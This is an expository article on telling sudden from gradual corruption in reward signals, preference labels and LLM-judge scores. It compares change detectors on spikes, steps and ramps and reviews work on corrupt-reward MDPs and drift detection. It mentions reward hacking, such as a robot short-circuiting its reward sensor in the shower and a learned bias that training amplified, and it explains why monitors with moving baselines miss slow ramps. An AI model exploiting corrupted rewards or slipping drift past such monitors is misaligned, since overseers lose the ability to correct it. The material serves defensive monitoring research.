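# Telling sudden from gradual corruption in reward signals, preference labels and grader scores

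## How training scores go wrong, and the shapes the error can take

Reward corruption is a difference between the score a machine-learning system receives in training and the score the intended standard would have given it. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. Developers use reinforcement learning to shape large language models after their initial training on text, so a model's eventual behaviour depends on far more scores than anyone could check by hand.

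A stream of training scores can go wrong suddenly or gradually. Anyone monitoring it has to distinguish these faults from each other and from cases where the grader (whatever assigns the score) is working correctly and the model has changed.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest grader is a program. It runs a model's code against a test suite, or compares the last line of a maths answer with the known solution, and returns pass or fail. In a computer game, the points counter is the grader. A program applies the same check every time, but the check covers only what its author thought of. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

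Much of what people want from a chatbot has no test suite, and here developers turn to preference labels. Human raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, developers then fit a reward model to these choices, that is, a second model that gives any answer a number, and train the chatbot to raise that number. The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as treating observed preferences as a noisy reflection of each item's hidden strength. If answers i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, then

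P(rater prefers i to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Two reward models fitted to the same raters can therefore give scores at different overall levels without either being wrong.

The remaining stream comes from a language model acting as judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has a rubric of weighted criteria. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights that apply divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right drug and 3 for a warning about side effects, and subtracts 2 for needlessly alarming the patient. An answer that names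 the drug, omits the warning and needlessly alarms the patient earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. If the judge overlooks the alarm, the same answer earns 0.625. No real judge is perfect, and even a very good one is expensive. On one medical benchmark, Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 tasks at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference judges, and at $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, one of the cheap models that supplied training rewards.

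Training uses the score in much the same way whatever the grader. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Plesner and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which standardises the scores within each prompt's group of answers, so an answer is reinforced only if it scores above the group's mean. If a judge began scoring every answer 0.05 higher, the average score would rise but training would not change, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. An error that favours some answers over others in the same group does change the update.

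### Corruption and noise

Engineers who work with sensors have long written a faulty reading as a sum. *CAFD*, a paper on diagnosing sensor faults, adds a noise term and a fault term to the true signal, and the same notation suits a stream of training scores:

yₜ = sₜ + cₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the score that training receives at time t, and it is the only term we can observe. The others are the score that the intended standard would give (sₜ), the corruption (cₜ), and noise that averages to zero (εₜ).

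Pass-or-fail scores don't fit the sum as well. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models the observed verdict as the true verdict, flipped with some probability. If a grader flips a share p of its verdicts at random, correct answers score 1 − p on average and wrong ones score p. The gap between them shrinks to 1 − 2p, but correct answers still score higher on average as long as p is below one half. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives a matching result for training. When one random decision flips all the test-based scores in a group together, the expected push on the model is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 0.3, the model still moves in the right direction on average, with 40% of the force. According to the paper, this result holds for its particular flipping rule, not for imperfect graders in general.

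Systematic errors can do more harm, and their frequency is a weak guide to how much. Plesner and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3 8B, under different judges and measured each judge's agreement with stronger reference judges by F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1. On the harder medical tasks, two of the judges had nearly the same F1, about 0.76. Training under one of them, Gemma 4 26B, gave one of the best results in the comparison. Training under the other, a copy of Qwen3 8B itself, left the model worse than before. The study did not trace which errors caused the failure, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

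### Spike, step and ramp

A count leaves out, among other things, how cₜ changes over time. Most of the discussion involves three shapes, and a weather station can illustrate each one.

A spike is a large deviation confined to one or a few observations, after which the stream returns to normal. An observer who writes 71 degrees for 17 makes one. In training, a test server that times out and returns zero for a single batch of good programs would do the same. (*CAFD* models spikes that recur at a fixed interval. Those in a training stream need not keep to a timetable.)

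A step is an abrupt, lasting change in level, where cₜ is 0 before some moment t₀ and a constant a from then on. A weather station that moves from the town centre to a cooler airport records lower temperatures from that day on. In training, a step can occur when the judge changes behind its interface. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that a provider can replace the version of a judge, or alter its instructions, without announcing it. In Li's experiments, a real change of version, from one Gemini model to another, raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

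A ramp is a deviation that grows slowly. As a city spreads around a weather station, the readings creep up with the warmth of the buildings. *Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Magnetic Brake System* gives the textbook form for a fault that starts at t₀ and reaches size a at t₁:

cₜ = a · (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀).

Real drift need not be linear. For example, raters may grow more tolerant of long answers in irregular bursts.

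The shape of an error also depends on how often someone checks for it. In one wind-turbine test, *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Actuator and Sensor Faults in PMSG-Based Wind Turbines* injects an error into a current sensor that builds up to 0.8 amperes over 15 seconds and then vanishes within 3 to 4 seconds. Reading the meter every second would show a ramp, but reading it once a minute would show one odd value or none. Similarly, if raters' judgments of a chatbot drift over six months and the developer fits a new reward model only at the end, the chatbot's training signal changes in a single step.

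### Sharp in time and sharp across situations

The word "sharp" has two meanings in this field. A fault is sharp in time if scores change abruptly from one day to the next, and sharp across situations if one situation's reward is very different from the rewards of similar situations, whatever the date.

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) use "spiky" to describe corruption across situations. They assume that the distance between situations can be measured, and that the true rewards of any two situations differ by no more than the distance between them (a Lipschitz condition). One of their test worlds is a small grid in which the reward rises by at most one point per move towards a goal. In a corrupted corner the agent observes 11 where the true reward is 6, while the cells next to it show 6 and 7. Comparing the corner with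 its neighbours exposes the corruption immediately, but a monitor that compares each day with the last would miss it, because the corner's reward stays at 11 over time.

The opposite case is a judge that starts scoring all answers slightly higher overnight. The change is abrupt in time, but similar answers still receive similar scores, so a check that compares the scores of similar answers doesn't detect it.

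A fault that never changes in the grader can even produce a ramp in the stream, because the model under training changes which situations it visits. The average corruption at time t is the corruption of each situation weighted by the share of time the model spends there:

average corruption at t = Σₛ dₜ(s) · c(s).

In the grid, the false corner is worth 5 extra points. If the agent spends 1% of its time there at first and 40% later, the average corruption rises from 0.05 to 2 points, even though the corner itself has not changed.

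OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. One reward, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, tended to score answers containing those words above answers to the same problem without them. This bias appeared in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit was sharply concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Yet it grew gradually, over several generations of models. OpenAI contrasts it with the usual bug, which shows up as a collapsing evaluation or a spiking metric and can be traced to one particular change.

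### Why identical scores can hide opposite truths

The standard formal treatment is due to Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities and collects a reward. A Corrupt Reward MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, ℛ, T, Ṙ, C⟩. The first four entries are the finite sets of states, actions and rewards and the transition function. Ṙ gives the true reward of each state, and C, the corruption function, turns a state and its true reward into the reward that the agent observes:

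R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. C maps every true reward to 1 in the shower state and leaves the reward unchanged elsewhere. Since C is a function, each visit to the shower returns the same false value, so averaging repeated readings doesn't remove the error as it would remove noise.

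The paper measures failure by regret, the shortfall in expected true reward compared with an optimal agent that knows which world it is in. The worst-case regret over a class ℳ of possible worlds is the largest such shortfall in any of them. The no-free-lunch theorem then reads as follows. Let the rewards be evenly spaced levels 0 = r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ = 1, and let the class allow every true reward function Ṙ: S → ℛ and every corruption function C: S × ℛ → ℛ. For any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

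Reg(ℳ, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π̌ of Reg(ℳ, π̌, s₀, t).

Every policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst policy's worst case.

Two tiny worlds show why. A robot can stand in the shower or bake in the kitchen, and it can move freely between those two places.

| | Shower, true | Shower, observed | Kitchen, true | Kitchen, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, no corruption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
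| World B, both readings reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it collects 70 points in world A and 30 in world B. A robot that knew which world it was in would collect 100 in either, so the worst-case regret is 70. Splitting the time evenly reduces this to 50, the minimum possible. That is half the regret of the worst policy, which stays in one room throughout and loses all 100 points in one of the worlds. The proof of the theorem constructs a similar mirror image for every world, with true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and a corruption function that undoes the reversal in the observed reward.

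A detector faces the same problem as the robot. It bases its alarms on observations, which are the same in worlds A and B, so if it raises no alarm in A, it raises none in B. The same problem applies to changes over time. A score that rises by 0.1 over a month is equally consistent with a model that improved under a steady grader and a model that stayed the same while the grader became more lenient.

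Everitt and colleagues remark that the theorem is unsurprising, since a class that admits every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows the need to decide what one is willing to assume. Weak assumptions help little. If the robot knows that at most one of its two readings is false, it can rule out world B, but three of the four possible combinations of true rewards remain. They also prove that agents can still do almost as badly as possible in worlds where only a few states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, even if the agents treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If ten states may be corrupt, the loss can reach 0.9 out of a possible 1 point per step. Assuming that corruption is always small would contradict every example in the paper, including the shower.

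*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves a similar limit for rewards that are both noisy and under attack. The proof constructs two worlds that no learner can tell apart from the observed rewards, even though the value of acting well differs between them. When honest rewards have no noise, a simpler version of the paper's algorithm fully recovers the guarantees of ordinary learning, so part of the difficulty comes from noise hiding the corruption.

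Every detector therefore rests on an assumption about the form corruption takes, and the literature offers three. Mancuso and colleagues treat corruption as isolated and sharp, so it stands out from its surroundings. The goblin episode supports a second view, that corruption is mostly gradual and builds up from small biases that training amplifies. Li's work supports a third, that separating either kind of corruption from real change requires a fixed reference outside the stream, such as a set of old answers with frozen human labels that the current judge rescores repeatedly.

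## How standard detectors respond to a spike, a step and a ramp

A change detector processes a stream one observation at a time and raises an alarm when the observations no longer match the baseline. Many standard designs come from factory quality control, where engineers want to catch a machine that has slipped out of adjustment without stopping the line over a single bad bolt. In each design, reducing false alarms increases the detection delay, by an amount that depends on the shape of the change.

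As an example, suppose scores have a baseline mean of 0 and independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation (sd) of 1. The spike adds 5 sd to one observation. The step adds 1 sd to every observation from some point on. The ramp adds another 0.025 sd with each observation, so it reaches 1 sd at the 40th and 3 sd at the 120th. Delays count from the first corrupted observation, and "ignoring noise" means every observation takes exactly its average value.

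### Limits, averages and running sums

The Shewhart chart tests each observation on its own. It raises an alarm when

|xₜ − μ₀| > 3σ,

where μ₀ is the baseline mean and σ the sd of the noise. On a healthy stream, noise alone crosses these limits about once in 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. The 5 sd spike crosses them 98% of the time. The 1 sd step does badly, because an observation still needs 2 sd of favourable noise to get over the limit. That happens 2.3% of the time, for an average wait of about 44 observations. Ignoring noise, the ramp would not cross until observation 121. In practice noise helps, and half of all streams have crossed by about observation 51, when the ramp stands at 1.3 sd.

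The chart is slow on the step because it throws away everything before the current observation. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some of it. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) gives the update as

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

starting from the target value. A small λ means a long memory. The average varies less than single observations do, so its limits are tighter: in the long run they settle at μ₀ ± 3σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), by the formula in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*. With λ = 0.1 they lie at ±0.69. The spike moves the average by only 0.5 and raises no alarm. Ignoring noise, the step crosses at observation 12 and the ramp at observation 37.

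The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, goes further and adds up the deviations. In the form that Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, teaches it, the chart for upward changes is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ > h.

Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps the sum near zero while the data are normal. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative stops earlier normal data from offsetting a later upward shift. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects downward shifts. The best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a step of 1 standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5, an approximation in Bourazas's lectures gives an average of about 940 observations between false alarms for the upward sum.

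The step adds an average of 0.5 to the sum per observation and triggers an alarm after about 10 observations, less than a quarter of the Shewhart delay. The spike raises the sum from zero to 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, just short of the threshold, and the sum then falls back to zero over the next nine observations. Upward noise of at least half an sd on the spike observation, which occurs 31% of the time, would push the sum over the threshold, so a CUSUM alarm does not prove that a change has lasted.

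On the ramp, the sum stays at zero until the deviation passes the allowance at observation 20, then grows at an increasing rate and crosses 5 at observation 40. With noise included, the alarm has gone off in about 80% of streams by then, because noise often lifts the sum above zero before the ramp passes the allowance. Bourazas dates a change from the last time the sum was at zero, which works for a step. For this ramp, the method dates the start about 20 observations too late because the reset holds the sum at zero until then, and an engineer who searches the logs at that point may find nothing.

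For a step of known size, the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of all detectors with the same average time between false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) restates this classical result. Bourazas also points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with an allowance of 3 and a threshold of 0, which makes it the best detector for a shift of 6 sd. Practitioners often run both charts together.

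### When the baseline has to come from the stream

So far μ₀ has been known. The Page-Hinkley test replaces it with x̄ᵢ, the average of all observations up to the ith:

mₜ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), with an alarm when mₜ minus its lowest value so far exceeds h.

The Page-Hinkley statistic would be the same as the CUSUM, with δ as the allowance, if the running average x̄ᵢ were fixed at the true mean. When 200 quiet observations precede the change, the difference between the two is still small. With δ = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, Page-Hinkley detects the step after 11 observations and the ramp after 42. The difference is larger for weak steps. A lasting step of 0.6 sd would bring the CUSUM to its threshold in about 50 observations, but the Page-Hinkley statistic peaks below 2 because the running average moves far enough towards the new level to cancel the excess over the allowance.

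ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, lets the data decide how much history to keep. It holds a window of recent observations and tries every way of cutting it into an older part of n₀ observations and a newer part of n₁. If the two averages differ by too much, it drops the older part. For noise with an sd of 1, leaving out a small correction term, "too much" means more than

√(2 · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(2n/δ)),

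where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ now sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 200 quiet observations behind it, δ = 0.002 and a rule that no part may be shorter than five, ADWIN ignores the spike, cuts after 29 observations of the step and after 55 of the ramp. The step figure is worse than the CUSUM's partly because ADWIN tests so many cuts at once and has to be strict about each. After a cut, the window contains only recent data. On a long ramp ADWIN therefore cuts, adapts and cuts again. A dashboard that shows only its current average looks healthy throughout, while a log of the cuts would show a stream that keeps moving in one direction.

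A Bayesian version gives probabilities instead of a yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length rₜ, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the current run either grows by one or ends. If H is the chance that a run ends (the hazard) and π is the probability that a run of length rₜ₋₁ gave to the new observation, then

P(rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + 1, x₁…xₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · π · (1 − H)

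P(rₜ = 0, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · π · H,

with the sum running over all earlier run lengths. Dividing by the total gives the probability of each run length.

After a spike, the method first gives a high probability to a change, then lowers it as ordinary readings arrive. This example uses H = 1/250, a rate Adams and MacKay use, and assumes that the mean of each new run is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 with an sd of 3. When the spike of 5 arrives after 200 quiet observations, the odds that a new run has begun rise to roughly 90 to 1. One ordinary reading of 0 brings the probability of the old run back to about 70%, and a second brings it to nearly 90%. Anyone who acts on the first jump will treat a spike as a step, and waiting two or three observations avoids this mistake. For the 1 sd step, ignoring noise, a change at the correct moment becomes more probable than no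 change only after about 18 observations.

Adams and MacKay define changepoints as abrupt and assume that all observations within a run come from one distribution. This fits one of their test cases well, a series of 4,050 magnetic readings from a borehole, where a drill passes from one layer of rock to the next. A ramp contains no such runs, so the algorithm can only approximate it with a staircase of short runs, and it reports several changes instead of one slow change.

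### Betting against "nothing has changed"

All these alarms depend on a threshold that someone must choose, and checking a stream repeatedly makes false alarms pile up. The betting e-process deals with repeated checking directly. It treats monitoring as a game that is fair as long as nothing has changed. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and before each score chooses a stake λₜ. For scores between 0 and 1 with baseline mean q₀, a bet that scores have fallen multiplies the wealth by

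eₜ = 1 + λₜ(q₀ − xₜ).

If the mean is still q₀, this multiplier averages 1, so the gambler expects no profit. Ville's inequality then limits the luck available. For wealth that never goes negative and does not grow on average,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a plan to quit at 100 would return more than 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. An alarm set to go off when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks.

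With a baseline of 0.5 and a stake of 1, a score of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.1. If scores stay at 0.4, the wealth passes 100 after 49 observations. A single score of 0, the worst possible spike, multiplies it by only 1.5. A lone outlier therefore has almost no effect on the e-process when scores are bounded and stakes are moderate.

For the normal series, the matching bet on a 1 sd rise multiplies wealth by exp(xₜ − 0.5). Log wealth therefore changes by xₜ − 0.5, the same amount the CUSUM adds, but it never resets. If the process starts with the fault and raises its alarm at a wealth of 100, it reaches 90 on the spike, so it raises no alarm, and it takes 10 observations to detect the step and 47 to detect the ramp. Without a reset, detection is slower if the process started long before the fault. After 200 quiet observations with this fixed stake, log wealth averages −100, and a 1 sd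 step would need another 200 observations just to recover the losses.

One remedy is to stake little while the data show no sign of a change. Another is the e-detector. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends e-processes to a change at an unknown time and gives explicit upper bounds on the worst-case average delay. The survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the detector combines separate e-processes, one for each possible time of change. Its guarantee applies to the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever raising one.

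The results in the table ignore noise unless marked otherwise, and the last four detectors do not share a false-alarm rate with the first three, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Detector and setting | 5 sd spike | 1 sd step | Ramp of 0.025 sd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 3 sd limits | alarm | about 44 (mean, with noise) | about 51 (median, with noise) |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1 | no alarm | 12 | 37 |
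| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | reaches 4.5, no alarm | about 10 (mean, with noise) | 40 |
| Page-Hinkley, same settings | no alarm | 11 | 42 |
| ADWIN, δ = 0.002 | no alarm | 29 | 55 |
| Bayesian run length, H = 1/250 | brief jump, then reversal | 18 | staircase of short runs |
| E-process, fixed 1 sd bet, α = 0.01 | reaches 90, no alarm | 10 | 47 |

Li compared three detectors on the same streams of scores that a judge gave to old answers with fixed human labels. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares the recent average with the baseline at the 5% level after every new reading. It raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. Repeated testing can produce rates this high, since just 27 independent tests at the 5% level have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Li calibrated a Page-Hinkley test on 60 separate drift-free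 streams, which held its false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected a real change of judge version in only 8% and 40% of runs. The e-process detected the change in 97% and 83% of runs, with about 3% false alarms and no calibration streams. All the changes were steps, so the ranking may not hold for ramps.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a ramp

Teams often compare each score with the average of the last few dozen, because scores can change even when nothing is wrong. For example, rewards should rise as a model trains. But this moving average also adjusts to corrupted scores, which can make the corruption harder to detect.

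Let a ramp grow by b per observation and let the baseline be the mean of the previous w observations. Once the ramp has filled the window, the current reading stands at bt and the baseline at b(t − (w + 1)/2). The gap is

b(w + 1)/2,

and t has dropped out. With b = 0.025 and w = 50 the gap is 0.64 sd. After 400 observations the stream has drifted by 10 sd, and the gap is still 0.64 sd. A 3 sd limit on this gap produces an alarm about once in 100 observations, against about once in 340 on a quiet stream. An engineer could easily write these off as ordinary false alarms.

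The CUSUM does better on this ramp. The gap of 0.64 exceeds its allowance of 0.5, so the sum still grows, though it crosses 5 at observation 71 instead of 40. But any ramp slower than 0.0196 sd per observation produces a gap below the allowance, so, ignoring noise, the sum stays at zero however far the stream drifts.

With a step, by contrast, the gap between the scores and the baseline starts at the full 1 sd and shrinks by 0.02 sd with each observation, so the CUSUM raises an alarm after 14 observations. After 50 observations, the corrupted level has become the baseline. If nobody acted on the first alarm, the detector will not raise another, even though every score is still wrong.

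A longer window widens the gap proportionally, but it also causes more alarms when the model really is improving. Only a fixed baseline never absorbs a ramp, and it makes sense only for quantities that should stay constant, such as the scores of old answers in an anchor set.

### How much longer a ramp takes

Given such a baseline, an idealised calculation shows the shortest delay one could hope for. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the e-process starts with wealth 1 when the fault begins, and the gambler always knows the exact deviation δₜ. The ideal bet multiplies wealth by exp(δₜxₜ − δₜ²/2) at each observation. Since xₜ now averages δₜ, log wealth grows by an average of δₜ²/2 per observation. The alarm comes when log wealth reaches L = ln(1/α).

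For a step of size δ, the total after n observations is nδ²/2. Setting it equal to L gives

n = 2L/δ².

Half the step takes four times as long. For a ramp of slope b, the total is the sum of b²t²/2 up to n, which is close to b²n³/6. Hence

n = (6L)^(1/3) · b^(−2/3).

At the alarm, the deviation is bn = (6Lb)^(1/3). The accumulated error, which is the sum of all the deviations up to that point, is about bn²/2 = ½(6L)^(2/3) · b^(−1/3). The figures below use α = 0.01, which gives L = 4.6.

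| Fault | Observations to alarm | Deviation at alarm (sd) | Accumulated error (sd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 sd | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Step of 0.5 sd | 37 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Ramp, 0.025 sd per observation | 35 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Ramp, 0.0025 sd per observation | 164 | 0.41 | 34 |
| Ramp, 0.00025 sd per observation | 762 | 0.19 | 73 |

A ramp that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect. When the detector catches it, the deviation is less than half as large, but more than twice as much error has accumulated. The smaller deviation is reassuring to someone who only wants to know how wrong the grader is today, but a model that has trained on all those scores has been exposed to the accumulated error.

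A more general theory gives the same exponents. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) study changes whose size varies after they begin. For a step, the classical delay is |log α|/D, where α is now one over the average time between false alarms and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per observation. In unit noise D is δ²/2, which gives the formula above. For other shapes, they replace nD, the expected total evidence after n observations, with a growth function g(n). For the linear ramp, g(n) is about b²n³/6. Setting this equal to |log α| gives a delay proportional to b^(−2/3), as before.

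Their paper also covers changes that fade. If the evidence per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only as fast as log n, and detection becomes extremely poor. For normally distributed data, this happens when the deviation shrinks like 1/√n. Even a detector with a perfect baseline may miss a fault that fades at this rate, but a fault that fades more slowly remains detectable.

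Real detectors do worse than the figures in the table because nobody knows the slope or the starting time in advance. The fixed 1 sd bet in the worked series took 47 observations to detect a ramp that ideal bets would catch in 35. Errors in the baseline also limit detection. A mean estimated from 200 observations is typically off by 0.07 sd, which affects the detector in the same way as a small permanent step. Ideal bets on a step of that size would raise a false alarm after about 1,800 observations. For very slow ramps, the quality of the baseline may matter more than the choice of detector.

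### Falling rewards in a frozen agent

Rewards also break the assumption that observations are independent. A robot that stumbles tends to earn low rewards for many steps in a row. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM set for one false alarm in 200 observations produces one in 38 when each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for this kind of data. They take an agent that has finished training and record its rewards over many episodes, each T steps long. These recordings give a mean for each step of the episode and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each step and the correlations between steps. The test then computes a weighted sum of new rewards, with the weights

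W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

that is, the column sums of the inverse covariance matrix. A sum below a threshold κ counts as deterioration. If rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the fault lowers every step by the same amount, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power.

A two-step episode shows the effect of the weights. Suppose the noise in the two steps is independent, with variances of 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The unweighted total falls by 2, but its noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so the fault is very hard to detect. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the sum falls by 1.01 and its noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so the drop is about five times larger relative to the noise. In one of the paper's environments, a simulated pendulum, the variances of different steps can differ by a factor of 100,000.

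Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by simulation. They draw whole episodes at random from the recordings, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and string them together into an artificial monitoring run. They apply all the tests to this run and keep the smallest p-value. They repeat this many times and choose the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it in 5% of healthy runs. In the experiments, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%.

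The experiments used the pendulum, a running two-dimensional "cheetah" and a walking humanoid. Each fault was a change in the environment, such as a larger penalty for movement or different gravity, and the agent had no chance to adapt. The weighted tests detected the fault in every run with a larger movement penalty, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test on the plain mean missed the fault even when the penalty had tripled, and CUSUM and a standard multivariate test also had very poor detection rates. In some cases the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because noise in the later steps hid the signal.

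The monitor ran with a short memory and a long one in parallel, 5 and 50 episodes for the cheetah. It quickly detected a 30% rise in the movement penalty with the short memory, but needed the long one to detect a 10% rise. The basic weighted test failed when the pendulum was made longer, because some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. A mixed version, which runs the plain mean and the multivariate test alongside a weighted one, worked in every scenario.

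This method requires an agent that no longer learns. In a plain-language summary of the work, Greenberg describes the setting as train, freeze, test and go to production. Because the agent is frozen, the recorded rewards remain a valid baseline. During training, the distribution of rewards changes with every update, so a fall below old recordings could have many causes. The faults in the experiments were abrupt switches to a modified environment, so the results show how well the method detects weak steps, but not how well it detects ramps.

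### The boiling frog experiment

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a preprint from March 2026, Hong (2026) injected gradual faults into what four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) observed about their own movement. Hong did not corrupt the rewards, so the findings carry over to grader scores only by analogy. A separate neural network, the world model, predicted each next observation, and the detectors monitored its squared prediction error.

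Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the first 300 were clean and served as a fixed baseline. After that, Hong added an offset that grew as ε·t. Hong tested 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5 and ran 80 episodes for each condition. Of the three types of detector tested, one compared a smoothed error with the baseline, another monitored the error's variance, and the third counted readings above a high percentile of the baseline.

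In all four robots, the detection rate rose from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of ε. For HalfCheetah, the threshold lay between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings. The thresholds were almost the same for larger and smaller world models. Hong interprets the threshold as a boundary below which the system absorbs drift as normal variation. The delay calculation suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of it, which is that a growing drift has only 700 steps in which to trigger the alarm. If a drift with a certain slope needs exactly 700 observations to trigger it, a drift with half that slope needs about 1,100 and goes undetected. A fairly sharp threshold would appear for any fixed baseline, and longer episodes would probably lower it.

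Hopper, a one-legged robot, produced the most worrying result. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had fired. The detectors needed about 50 steps of corrupted data to fire. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness". About half of Hopper's episodes ended in a fall even with almost no drift, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. With any robot, though, a detection delay is short or long only relative to the time a fault takes to do damage.

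A CUSUM with a textbook threshold will raise many false alarms on correlated data, but calibration can reduce them. Greenberg and Mannor brought their CUSUM's false alarm rate down to about 5% by calibrating it on recorded episodes. Hong reports a CUSUM that raised false alarms in more than 95% of drift-free runs, but goes too far in also concluding that CUSUM-type methods are fundamentally unsuited to such data. A more serious problem is that Greenberg and Mannor's calibrated CUSUM missed most faults.

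The preprint's boldest claim is that every detector completely misses periodic drift. Hong added an offset of ε·sin(2π·0.01·t), a wave that repeats every 100 steps, and reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero even at ε = 0.5. But for the same ε, the linear drift is much larger, because it is multiplied by time and reaches 700ε by the end of the episode, while the wave never exceeds ε. In Hong's illustration, with ε = 0.01, the linear offset grows to 7 and raises the power of the error signal to 202 times the baseline, while the periodic offset stays within 0.01 and leaves the power unchanged. Because the root-mean-square sizes of the two offsets differ by a factor of about 570, we can learn little about periodicity from this comparison.

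Unequal size is only part of the explanation. The largest wave, with an amplitude of 0.5, has the same peak as a linear drift with a slope of about 0.0007. For Ant, the slope thresholds for detecting linear drift ran from 0.0001 to 0.001, so some settings caught ramps that ended smaller than a wave they missed. At the low end of that range, there may be a real effect beyond size.

Hong's explanation for it is doubtful, however. The positive and negative halves of the wave are supposed to cancel out, but the detectors monitor a squared error, which is positive for both halves. The zeros are also odd, because in Walker2d the detectors fired in 12 to 44% of episodes with practically no drift. It is hard to see how they could fire in almost none with a wave added, unless false alarms were subtracted from the wave results. A fair test would compare drifts of similar size, such as a wave with an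 amplitude of 7 and the ramp with a slope of 0.01.

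## The view that corruption is isolated and sharp

The change detectors above compare a score with earlier scores. Comparing it with the scores of similar situations requires no history, but this works only if corruption affects a few situations and moves their scores far from their neighbours'.

### Why a false score might stand out

Many faults have a local cause. The house robot's sensor short-circuits only in the shower. A camera used to check whether a table is clean may fail only when the sun shines straight into the lens. True quality usually changes more gradually. For example, a robot arm that stops one centimetre closer to a cup has done only slightly better.

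Harmful faults also tend to be large. A false score draws an agent away from its task only if it is higher than the score the agent would get by doing the task, so the faults most worth exploiting should be among the easiest to see.

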